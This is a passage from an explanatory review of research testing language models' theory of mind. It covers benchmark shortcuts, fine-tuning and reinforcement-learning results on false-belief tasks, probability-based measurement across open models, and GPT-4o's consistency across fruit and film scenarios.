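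The small models' success is good evidence that a model trained on these two benchmarks doesn't need much theory of mind to solve them. It is weaker evidence about a large model that answers the questions without such training, because the small models could learn a pattern from thousands of examples, and a large model might answer in another way. Soubki and Rambow's check can therefore show that a shortcut may be available, but not that a particular model used it.

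### Searching for stories that models get wrong

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to make generated stories harder and more varied. In their system, ExploreToM, a language model first proposes a plausible setting, such as a kitchen with an apple in it. A program then builds a plot from actions such as entering a room, salting the apple, telling someone a fact in private or watching in secret. Each action has a hand-written rule for how it changes the world and what every character believes, so the program can work out the correct answers without a language model.

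The program searches for difficult plots by giving each unfinished plot *s* a cost:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g* is the target model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far. The second term, *h*, is smaller when random continuations tend to meet the researcher's requirements, such as having three characters. The program extends the plots with the lowest total, which are those whose questions the model gets wrong and that are likely to meet the requirements. A language model can then rewrite the finished plot as natural prose.

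On questions about a single character's belief, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% on the hardest kind of story to 77% on the easiest. The 9% shows that the search works, but it is a poor estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary stories because the program selected these stories for their difficulty.

Much of ExploreToM's difficulty also came from keeping track of events rather than from conflicting beliefs. In about half of the questions, the answer was the same whichever character the question was about, so the model only had to keep track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of these questions right, compared with 58% of the questions in which the characters' beliefs could differ. Keeping track of events is an auxiliary task demand, so a low ExploreToM score may underestimate a model's theory of mind.

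Sclar and colleagues also used their stories to fine-tune Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 79,700 questions. They then tested it on five older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 27-point gain on ToMi is impressive, but ToMi's stories are closely related to the ExploreToM stories used for training. Characters in ToMi enter rooms, leave them and move objects, and ExploreToM's plots include all of these actions. The gains were much smaller on BigToM and OpenToM, and there was none on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the length of its conversations, which can be more than three times as long as anything in the training set.

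A further experiment varied the share of training stories in which at least one question required theory of mind. Models trained on more of these stories did better on ToMi, so familiarity with the format was not enough. The models may have been learning to track beliefs. Another possible explanation is that models trained only on stories in which everyone knows the truth learned to always name the object's current location, which is the wrong answer whenever a ToMi character is mistaken.

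### Half a billion parameters against GPT-4o

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training on these benchmarks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets a story, a question and the correct answer, and training makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and a program scores the result. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. The program also added 1 point if the response followed the required layout and subtracted 1 if it didn't, but it did not score whether the reasoning made sense. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average.

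The researchers trained five open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 3,200 questions, of which 1,200 came from ExploreToM. The other 2,000 were in the style of Hi-ToM, a benchmark in which five characters move an object and leave one by one. A first-order Hi-ToM question asks where Ella thinks the tomato is. A fourth-order question asks where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is. They trained the models on questions up to the third order and kept 600 fourth-order questions for testing. They also tested the models on ToMi, the only test benchmark that contributed nothing to the training set.

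| Parameters | Fourth-order: before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | ToMi: before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
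| 7 billion, long-text version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

Without this training, GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the fourth-order questions and 62.0% on ToMi. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters beat it on both. A model 14 times as large scored only about six points higher than the small one on the fourth-order questions. If these questions required reasoning about four minds at once, one would expect size to matter more.

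Fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning, although the fine-tuned models had learned only to give answers. With a quarter of the training data, the smallest model still reached 80.3% on the fourth-order questions and 78.4% on ToMi, but the 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 92.7% to 69.3% on the fourth-order questions.

When Lu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM plots rewritten as natural prose, it scored 78.0%, up from 45.4% before training, so the trained models weren't just relying on exact wording or the position of a sentence. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.0% on the bare plots, but part of that gap may be due to the answer key. In a check by Sclar and colleagues, a human reader agreed with the key on 99% of questions about bare plots and 89% of those about rewritten ones.

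Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. A model that has learned to answer immediately may stop working through problems that need several steps.

### What the small models wrote

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's written reasoning longer as its accuracy improves, but it made the smaller Qwen models' reasoning shorter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88.4% less after training, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. In one example, the smallest model filled the space for its reasoning with "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, and then gave an answer.

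The 3-billion-parameter model also answered a ToMi question correctly after faulty reasoning. In the story, Ava leaves the dining room, and Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. Asked where Emily thinks Ava will look for the pumpkin, the model correctly answered the basket, but it explained that the story never mentioned anyone moving the pumpkin. If the model relied on that explanation, it reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

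Lu and colleagues count this model among those that collapsed, but their own ratings don't fully support that. GPT-4.1 rated the model's reasoning on fourth-order questions at 0.42 out of 1 before training and 0.60 afterwards, so the reasoning became shorter but apparently better. The long-text model's reasoning improved from 0.52 to 0.72 and stayed long. DeepSeek-v3, a much larger model without the training, had the highest rating, 0.83, but answered only 58.7% of the questions correctly.

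To test whether the reasoning was useful, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini. With the long-text model's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. However, the answer sometimes appears before that sentence too. In their example about the tomato, the reasoning includes Ella's belief that the tomato is in the red envelope three times before the conclusion.

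These results show that a model can do well on these benchmarks without writing out any belief tracking. It might still track beliefs internally, as people do when they answer a question about Sally without explaining themselves. Whether written reasoning reflects what a model did is a separate question.

### How far the gains carry

Testing a model on questions less similar to its training data is a better way to find out what it has learned. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) also used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model. They trained seven copies, one on each possible combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each benchmark in the combination. The "before" scores come from the model without this training, when asked to reason step by step.

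| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, orders 1 to 3 | Hi-ToM, order 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| FANToM, two-option questions | The same kind of question | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| FANToM, two-option questions | FANToM, list questions | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| All seven combinations | OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |

The list questions are the most informative because they are about the same sort of conversations as the two-option questions, but ask the model to name every character who knows a fact or could answer a question. A model that had learned to keep track of who knows what should have improved on both kinds of question.

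The size of the gain on the two-option questions is also misleading. A score of 27% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the untrained model must have systematically favored the wrong option. Reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 73% without improving its understanding of the conversations.

None of the seven models clearly improved on OpenToM as a whole. The model trained only on FANToM may have improved on the simplest questions, which ask where a character thinks an object is. It scored 90% on them, compared with 79% before training. But there were only 100 of those questions, and with seven models and four kinds of question, one difference of this size could easily be chance. Other OpenToM questions ask about things like how full a container is, so a model could be better at tracking beliefs and still get these questions wrong.

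Lu and colleagues' gains on ToMi are consistent with these results. ToMi and Hi-ToM both consist of short sentences about people leaving rooms and objects changing containers. The gains carried over to similar stories, but not to longer narratives or to a new type of question.

### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

After training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM, Sarangi and Salam's model scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order. They take this as their strongest evidence that the model was exploiting the benchmark, since deeper nesting should be harder for anyone reasoning about nested beliefs. They do not identify the pattern it exploited.

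One candidate follows from Hi-ToM's rule that characters see everything that happens until they leave. If nobody tells anyone else anything, the correct answer is therefore where the object was when the first of the characters *named in the question* left. A cruder rule would be to answer with where the object was when anyone first left.

Suppose a story has five characters and the question names some of them at random. A fourth-order question names four, so it includes the first to leave 80% of the time. A first-order question names one, so it includes the first to leave 20% of the time. Suppose also that when the first to leave is not named, the crude rule is still right 20% of the time because the object happens not to have moved. The table compares the rule's expected accuracy under these assumptions with the accuracy of a copy of the model that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order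 questions.

| Order | First to leave is named | Expected score of the crude rule | Model's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 36% | 35.0% |
| Second | 40% | 52% | 52.5% |
| Third | 60% | 68% | 73.3% |
| Fourth | 80% | 84% | 85.8% |

The match is close partly because the 20% allowed for luck was chosen to fit. Some Hi-ToM stories also have several rounds or characters who tell each other things, so the match doesn't prove that the model used the crude rule. It does show how a shortcut could make fourth-order questions the easiest.

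The model that trained on all three lower orders must have done something better than follow the crude rule, which would get only about 36% of first-order questions right. It may have learned to find the first *named* character to leave. That does require knowing who saw what, but it doesn't require reasoning about what one character thinks another believes, which is what fourth-order questions are supposed to test.

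### Was the ability missing before training?

Gains like these don't show that the models had no theory of mind and merely learned a trick, because children also get better at false-belief tasks with training. Setoh and colleagues' toddlers, for example, did better when the practice questions offered a choice of pictures. It is more sensible to conclude that practice helped them show what they could do, or helped them with some other part of the task, than that a question about a ball taught them what beliefs are.

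Training can also raise a model's score by teaching it things other than theory of mind. Hi-ToM's full instructions include the rules that characters tend to lie and that they tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did. Nobody could work out these rules by understanding people. Lu and colleagues left them out of their prompts, so an untrained model had no way to know them. A trained model could pick them up from the answers, and some of its improvement may have come from doing so.

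A low score before training is weak evidence that the ability was absent. Sarangi and Salam's untrained model scored 44.4% on Hi-ToM but 79% on OpenToM's simplest belief questions. It could apparently do some of what Hi-ToM requires when the questions were in a different form.

The failure to transfer is evidence against the claim that training *gave* the models a general theory of mind. If it had, the model that mastered FANToM's two-option questions should have done better on the lists. This conclusion applies to fairly short training and to small models, the largest of which had eight billion parameters.

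### Can new test items solve the problem?

Hu and colleagues argue that writing new test items, even very unusual ones, cannot solve the problem of training away. They recommend testing open-weight models instead, because a published copy does not change after the test.

Taken literally, their claim is too strong. Their own example of a program that looks up products in a table shows why, since a new multiplication problem would expose it. Researchers could similarly write new stories, keep them private and run them once on a dated version of a closed model that the developer has promised not to change. The model cannot have learned the answers to stories that did not exist when its training ended, so training on those items would not explain a pass.

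This works only once, because the developer has the stories after the test, and a later version's success on them is open to the same doubt. Researchers who want to measure progress would need a fresh set each time and would have to show that it was as hard as the last. They would also have to trust the developer's promise that a dated version has stayed the same, because outsiders cannot check. Hu and colleagues' advice is sound for anyone who wants to follow a model over time or let others repeat the test.

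New test stories can also be too similar to the training stories. Lu and colleagues' smallest model scored 88.2% on fourth-order questions it had never seen, but it had trained on thousands of questions from the same kind of story. A developer could likewise respond to Ullman's transparent bag by training a model on ten thousand stories about glass jars and plastic boxes. The model might then pass any new story about a transparent container, and a single test on new stories would not be enough to tell why.

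Publishing a model's weights does not remove this worry either, because the weights don't reveal what text it was trained on. A better safeguard is to ask about the same new story in several ways, such as where Anna will look, which characters would be surprised and who could correct her. Training Sarangi and Salam's model on one type of question did not help it with another, so a model that had only learned a format would probably get some of these questions wrong.

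## Word statistics and ways of asking in 41 open models

Open-weight models stay the same, and researchers can also read the probability a model gives to each possible next word, not just the word it produces. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities in 41 models, using a single set of false-belief stories.

The researchers wanted to learn about people as well as models. Some psychologists think children learn about other minds partly from language, such as conversation and verbs like "know" and "believe". A language model can help test this idea because it learns mainly from text. If it answers as people do, language could in principle be enough to teach someone the answers. If it falls short, people may be drawing on something besides language.

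### The stories and the score

The stories come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an earlier test of GPT-3. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. In the false-belief version, he goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before he goes out. In both versions, he comes home and wants to put out the wine. The model then completes the last sentence, which begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

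There are 12 such scenarios, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. Every passage mentions both places twice. The versions vary four features with two values each: whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence contains "thinks", which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. A model that always named the place mentioned last would therefore get only half the answers right.

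The score for each passage compares the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log *p*(start location) − log *p*(end location)

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10%. The log odds, using natural logarithms, are −1.20 − (−2.30) = 1.10. A positive number means the model gives "garage" the higher probability, which is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it. Probabilities of 3% and 1% would give the same result, because only the ratio matters.

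### Models against people

The 41 models came from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters) | 74.5% |
| GPT-3 in the earlier study | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

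In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds were reliably lower, as they should be, when the character had seen the move. The other 27 may have responded too weakly for a test with 12 scenarios to detect. Accuracy generally rose with model size, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But when Trott and colleagues tested seven more models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, the best scored 73.4%, slightly below the much smaller OLMo 2.

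They then checked whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For each model, they predicted every person's answer from the model's log odds and the wording of the passage. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for all 41 models, so the log odds had not captured everything about the character's knowledge that affected people's answers. Even the log odds that matched people best accounted for only 26% of the variation in human answers from passage to passage.

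The study does not establish that language alone cannot teach this, because it left out the leading closed models, which the researchers think would plausibly do better. The human score is also complicated by the exclusion of many participants. In the earlier study, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, gave each one passage and kept 613. They excluded 513 for wrongly answering at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. This was sensible, since three-quarters of the wrong answers named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention.

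The models were not filtered this way. GPT-3 answered both questions correctly for 86% of the items, but its 74.5% accuracy also counts the items where it did not. People were right 55.8% of the time before any exclusions, and those who named one of the two places were right 73.1% of the time, slightly below GPT-3. So the 82.7% is the accuracy of people who had followed the events. A fair comparison would score each model only on passages whose events it could also report.

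If a future model matched people exactly, that would show that these answers can be learned from text. It would not show that people learn them that way, or how the model produces them. "It has only learned word statistics" describes where a model's abilities came from. A model might learn from text to repeat labels, or to keep track of what each character knows. So learning from word statistics, unlike label-repeating, is not a rival explanation to theory of mind.

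In the earlier study, Trott and colleagues describe two positions that would make experiments on this question largely unnecessary. According to the "duck test", anything that behaves as if it attributes beliefs does attribute them. According to "axiomatic rejection", language models cannot attribute beliefs because they lack things like a body and a social life. Trott and colleagues endorse neither position, and think further experiments should address whether models and people use similar processes.

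### How 50% can hide a response

Accuracy depends only on which place gets the higher probability, so it can miss how a model's probabilities respond to what the character knows. The table shows three invented models. For each model, the log odds are the same in every passage of a given type.

| Model | David missed the move (should be positive) | David saw the move (should be negative) | Accuracy | Difference |
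|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.7 | 50% | 1.5 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 100% | 0.2 |

Model A always gives the fridge a higher probability than the garage, so it is right when David saw the move, wrong when he didn't, and scores 50%. But its probability for the garage, counting only these two answers, is 45% when David was away and 15% when he was watching. Model B also scores 50%, but its probabilities are the same in both cases. Model C's probabilities barely differ between the cases, yet it gets everything right because it has no overall bias toward either place, so a small difference is enough to change its answer.

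Model A is plausible. Trott and colleagues analysed all 41 models together and also found an average difference of 1.5. One of the larger models, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, was right only 57.8% of the time, but its log odds still varied reliably with what the character knew.

This kind of response is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two types of story also differ in wording. In one, David watches Marta, and in the other, she acts "while David is gone". A model might have learned that characters go back to the first place after such a phrase, without working out what David knows. Trott and colleagues favour a remedy from Halina (2015), a philosopher writing about chimpanzees, who suggests varying the reason for not seeing, for example closed eyes, a turned head or a barrier. An animal that treats all of these alike has probably grasped what they have in common.

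### "David thinks"

The wording of the last sentence also affected the answers. Both people and models were more likely to answer "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". "Garage" is correct only if David didn't see the wine being moved.

The earlier study had found this effect in GPT-3. In 2026 Trott and colleagues also found it in the answers of the 613 people, where its size was about average compared with the models (49th percentile). But what David knew affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

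Their explanation is that "thinks" often signals doubt. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge, and that David knows it too, would more naturally say that David *knows* it is there, so a reader who sees "thinks" may suspect that David is wrong. A model could learn this pattern of usage from text.

Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the test. A model that answered "garage" whenever it saw "thinks" would get a perfect score on a set of false-belief stories that all ended in "David thinks". On the balanced set, the same rule would get half of the "David thinks" questions right. The cue can inflate a score, but using it doesn't show that a model lacks theory of mind, because people use it too, and it can even be a reasonable inference about why the narrator chose that word. The important question is whether a model also responds to David's knowledge when the wording stays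 the same.

Someone who judges models by how closely their behaviour matches people's would count this shared bias in a model's favour, but it is weaker evidence about whether people and models share a process. Although the human effect falls in the middle of the models' effects, a typical model does not necessarily resemble people, because those effects ranged from more than ten times the human effect to one in the opposite direction.

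The cue may also have contributed to the failures on Ullman's altered stories. In all eight, GPT-3.5 gave the answer he counted as wrong a higher probability after a sentence directly about belief than after an indirect one. Kosinski had added his own indirect sentences because he was worried about this effect. The two kinds of sentence differ in other ways, so the word "believes" may explain only some of the gap. But a direct question about belief is apparently not a neutral test of whether a model treats a character as mistaken.

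### Forks are usually in kitchens

A model's knowledge of the world can also look like belief tracking. In the example from Hu and colleagues, Sally moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. Suppose a model ignores the story's events but gives "kitchen" 7.4 times the probability of "bedroom". Its log odds for kitchen over bedroom are always 2. The table shows its log odds in the usual form, start location over end location.

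| Fork starts in | During the move, Anne is | Log odds | Correct answer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | away | 2 | kitchen | right |
| Kitchen | watching | 2 | bedroom | wrong |
| Bedroom | away | −2 | bedroom | wrong |
| Bedroom | watching | −2 | kitchen | right |

Letting Anne watch the move reveals the model's flaw just as reliably as swapping the rooms does. Comparing the log odds is even more useful, because for either starting room they are the same whether Anne is away or watching. The difference is therefore zero, as it should be for a model that ignores her.

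The same comparison helps protect the study of 41 models from a model's bias about where wine is kept. None of the four features that vary in its passages swaps the two places, so the wine always goes from the garage to the fridge. A model with a strong bias towards the fridge will lean towards that answer in every version. This can lower its accuracy on false-belief stories, but it shifts the log odds in both types of story by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the bias. Model A may therefore be responding to David's knowledge and also have a strong bias towards the fridge.

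The model may also lean towards the fridge because it has information that the wine is there and can't disregard it. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a design that can test this, adapted from Birch and Bloom's 2007 study of people. There are four containers, and the character always wrongly believes that an object is in the blue one. The model is told either that the object is now in "another container" or exactly which one. It then gives the percentage chance that she will look first in each.

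Her belief is the same in every version, so the percentages should be too. If the red container gets a higher percentage when the model is told that the object is there, that information is affecting its prediction about her. In one version, the red container has also moved to where the blue one used to be. That gives her another reason to look there, so the experimenters can check whether the information has more influence when the resulting prediction is plausible.

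### Asking a question or reading the probabilities

A model asked to give percentages in words has to understand the request and then report on something it would otherwise simply do. Reading its probabilities directly requires neither step. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, studied how much this difference matters for knowledge of language.

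The direct method gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The alternative puts the same words in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. If a model's answers about its own predictions were perfectly accurate, the two methods would give the same result.

They compared the methods on six models in four experiments. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking. One exception was the smallest model, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less closely the answers agreed with the direct measurements.

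Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors do show the limits of its competence, because a person can correct a slip when given more time, while extra time doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that the knowledge may be present in a model's probabilities even if the model can't use it to answer a question. They point out that models can also correct errors after seeing worked examples or writing out their reasoning.

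Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these extra demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to do with younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. None of the tasks was about theory of mind. One problem was to find the price of a coat, given that a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat.

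The correct answer is $1.50, and the tempting one is $3. In the demanding version, the model had to write an answer, while in the easier one the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to these two answers. A model can pass the easier version and fail the demanding one. For example, if it gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, the tempting one 10% and some irrelevant reply 25%, it passes the easier version but may well write the irrelevant reply in the demanding one.

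The gap between the easier and the more demanding method was reliably larger for smaller models in completing digit patterns, predicting words and judging grammar. Problems like the one about the coat showed the same trend, but not reliably, and larger models strongly favored the tempting answers. In the Pythia family, the gap changed little with size in several tasks. The researchers also tested ten copies of one model, saved during training, on digit patterns and word prediction, and its abilities showed up earlier in training with the easier method. The size at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on how it is tested.

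This is a good reason not to conclude much from a small model's failure on false-belief questions, but the way of asking made only a small difference in the false-belief results. GPT-3 scored 74.5% when Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave the two places, and 73.4% when they took its most probable word as the answer. Hu and Frank would predict a small gap, since GPT-3 was a large model.

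In the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues also asked the 21 instruction-trained models a question, such as where David thinks the wine is, in the format those models were trained on. Average accuracy was 62%, compared with 59.4% when they completed a sentence. The best models did not improve.

This small advantage for questions is compatible with Hu and Levy, because the models did not have to report on their own predictions. The researchers started the answer for them, with "David thinks the wine is in the", and again compared the probabilities of the two places. The result makes it unlikely that these models did badly only because nobody had asked them a question. Other demands, such as following the events, were the same in both formats.

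### When the answers appear during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same 192 passages to copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed near chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The smallest, with one billion parameters, did no better than Pythia. Only the 7-billion and 13-billion models improved, and they did so late in training.

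So a model needed to be large and to be trained on a great deal of text. The 2022 study cites an estimate that a child hears 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on tens of thousands of times more. People evidently need far less text, though they also learn from sources that these models lack.

The next table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model preferred the start location, averaged over the saved copies. The percentages follow from the accuracies Rivière and colleagues report.

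| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Changing what David knew shifted these figures by 8 to 18 points, while changing the last sentence shifted them by 28 to 38, so on average the wording had a much bigger effect than the character's knowledge. The average includes early copies of the model that could do very little. By the end of the main phase of training, the model scored slightly above chance on false-belief stories without "thinks", and later training in following instructions raised its score further.

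But part of that late improvement may reflect a change in response bias. Accuracy on false-belief stories without "thinks" rose suddenly at about the time that accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" fell. Both changes mean the model had become more likely to name the start location.

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the model could follow the story, which they call situation modelling. They asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who had put it in its first location and who had moved it to the second. On the questions about where the object was and who had moved it, the 13-billion-parameter model generally improved earlier than on the false-belief stories and reached higher accuracy. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events, but also if the model was simply getting better at everything, since it would learn the easier questions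 first.

The model did badly when asked who had put the object in its original place. In the wine story, this is like answering that Marta stored the wine in the garage, when David expects to find it there because he put it there himself. The model still did badly when the researchers reworded the questions about the two characters to match, so the different verbs in the original questions were not the cause.

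The model also made mistakes about what Marta believed. She always knows where the wine is, because she moved it. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. It also favored the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, even though that doesn't affect what Marta knows. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in Ullman's story about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

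This makes the response to David's knowledge harder to interpret. All 192 original passages ask about the character who may have missed the move, so a model could respond correctly by favouring the start location whenever *anyone* in the story had missed it, without tracking who. Asking about Marta as well would show whether a model uses that rule, because the correct answer about her is the same whether or not David was in the room.

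## Whether a correct answer carries over to an equivalent task or to action

If a model has inferred what David knows about the wine, it should be able to use this for more than finishing a sentence. It should make a matching prediction about someone in the same position who is choosing a film. It should also be able to infer David's beliefs from his actions and, in a game with him, base its own moves on what it predicts he will do. A shortcut that works for one type of story is unlikely to work for all these tasks.

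Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way, looking for three properties that a single causal model of mental states and behaviour should have. *Coherence* means systematically combining beliefs, desires and costs to predict actions. *Abstractness* means making the same predictions in situations that differ only on the surface. *Consistency* means that if a model explains an action by some mental state, it would also predict that action from that mental state. Like computation matching, these criteria are about how a model reaches its answers, but a model could be abstract and consistent without reasoning as people do.

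### Fruit and films

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, so he has to rely on his beliefs about the contents. GPT-4o received a description of what he believed, which fruit he liked and what the containers actually held, then predicted which container he would open.

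The question varies in what Jason believes is in the two containers (nine combinations), which fruits he likes (both, only apples or only oranges) and what the containers actually hold (nine combinations). This makes 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 versions. GPT-4o answered all of them, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

They compared these with the predictions of HumanToM, a set of rules for a rational Jason. Under these rules, he opens the box unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes, in which case crossing the room can be worth the effort. Reduced versions of HumanToM leave out beliefs, desires or costs. The Cost version uses only the distance and always predicts that he opens the box.

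GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM more than with any of the reduced versions. This agreement is less impressive because HumanToM predicts the box 85% of the time, so always answering "box" would match it that often. But GPT-4o agreed less with Cost than with HumanToM, and it sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o might have a coherent theory of mind.

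In the second setting, MovieWorld, someone at a foreign film festival doesn't speak the local language and can choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Both last two hours. He believes that each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Every question about fruit has a counterpart about films, with the earlier film in place of the box.

GPT-4o's predictions were again closest to HumanToM, but agreed with it less than before. The researchers then compared GPT-4o's answers in one setting with its answers in the other. They also gave GPT-4o an action and asked for the beliefs or desires behind it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly.

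| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, given the desires and the action | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Desires, given the beliefs and the action | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a model with an abstract theory of mind to show correlations close to 1, and concluded that GPT-4o lacked such a theory. They thought its results on beliefs might be a partial exception. Even those results could have come from a shortcut, because the questions about beliefs also included what the containers or films really were. A model that always reported the truth as the character's belief would give matching answers in both settings without considering what the character did.

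### Is a 90-minute wait like a 50-step walk?

The researchers attribute GPT-4o's weaker agreement with HumanToM in MovieWorld to the change from a burden of effort to a burden of time. But the burden is also larger in MovieWorld. Crossing a room takes less than a minute, and someone who would do that for an apple might not wait an hour and a half for a film.

Besides cost, the options differ in whether Jason can take only the part he likes. If a box holds both apples and oranges and he dislikes oranges, he can take an apple, but he can't watch only the action half of an action-romance.

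As an invented example, suppose a reasoner follows HumanToM for fruit, but for films it assumes that someone who likes action and dislikes romance finds an action-romance hardly better than a pure romance. It therefore predicts that this person will wait for a pure action film but not for a mixed one.

| He believes the near option is | He believes the far option is | Prediction for fruit | Prediction for films |
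|---|---|---|---|
| What he dislikes | What he likes | Far | Far |
| What he dislikes | Mixed | Far | Near |
| Mixed | What he likes | Near | Far |
| Any other combination | | Near | Near |

If the reasoner treats people with the opposite tastes the same way, its predictions match in 23 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. Yet the correlation between the two settings is only 0.41, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 0.48, because the far option is so rarely the right answer that four differences are enough to lower the correlation. The reasoner applies the same theory in both settings and gets different answers because films differ from fruit. There is no evidence that GPT-4o reasoned this way, but its correlation does not rule out an abstract theory of mind.

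The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to explain away. It is low partly because opening the nearest box often reveals nothing about Jason's tastes. Under HumanToM's rules, that action is compatible with all three sets of tastes for five of the nine combinations of beliefs. GPT-4o then had to guess, and it could reasonably guess that most people like both apples and oranges, but not that most like both action films and romances. But some actions narrowed down the character's tastes, and a model that used them well should have given more similar answers in those cases.

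People's answers to the same questions would help to settle this. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a set of rules rather than with people, and they expected near-perfect correlations on theoretical grounds. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 would be no evidence against it if people's predictions about fruit and films correlated at 0.5, but the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger if people's correlated at 0.95. The researchers could also ask people how long a wait they would dislike as much as a 50-step walk, and use films that are purely one genre.

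### From the action back to the mind

A model might have one theory for fruit and another for films, each internally consistent. To test this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences within each setting.

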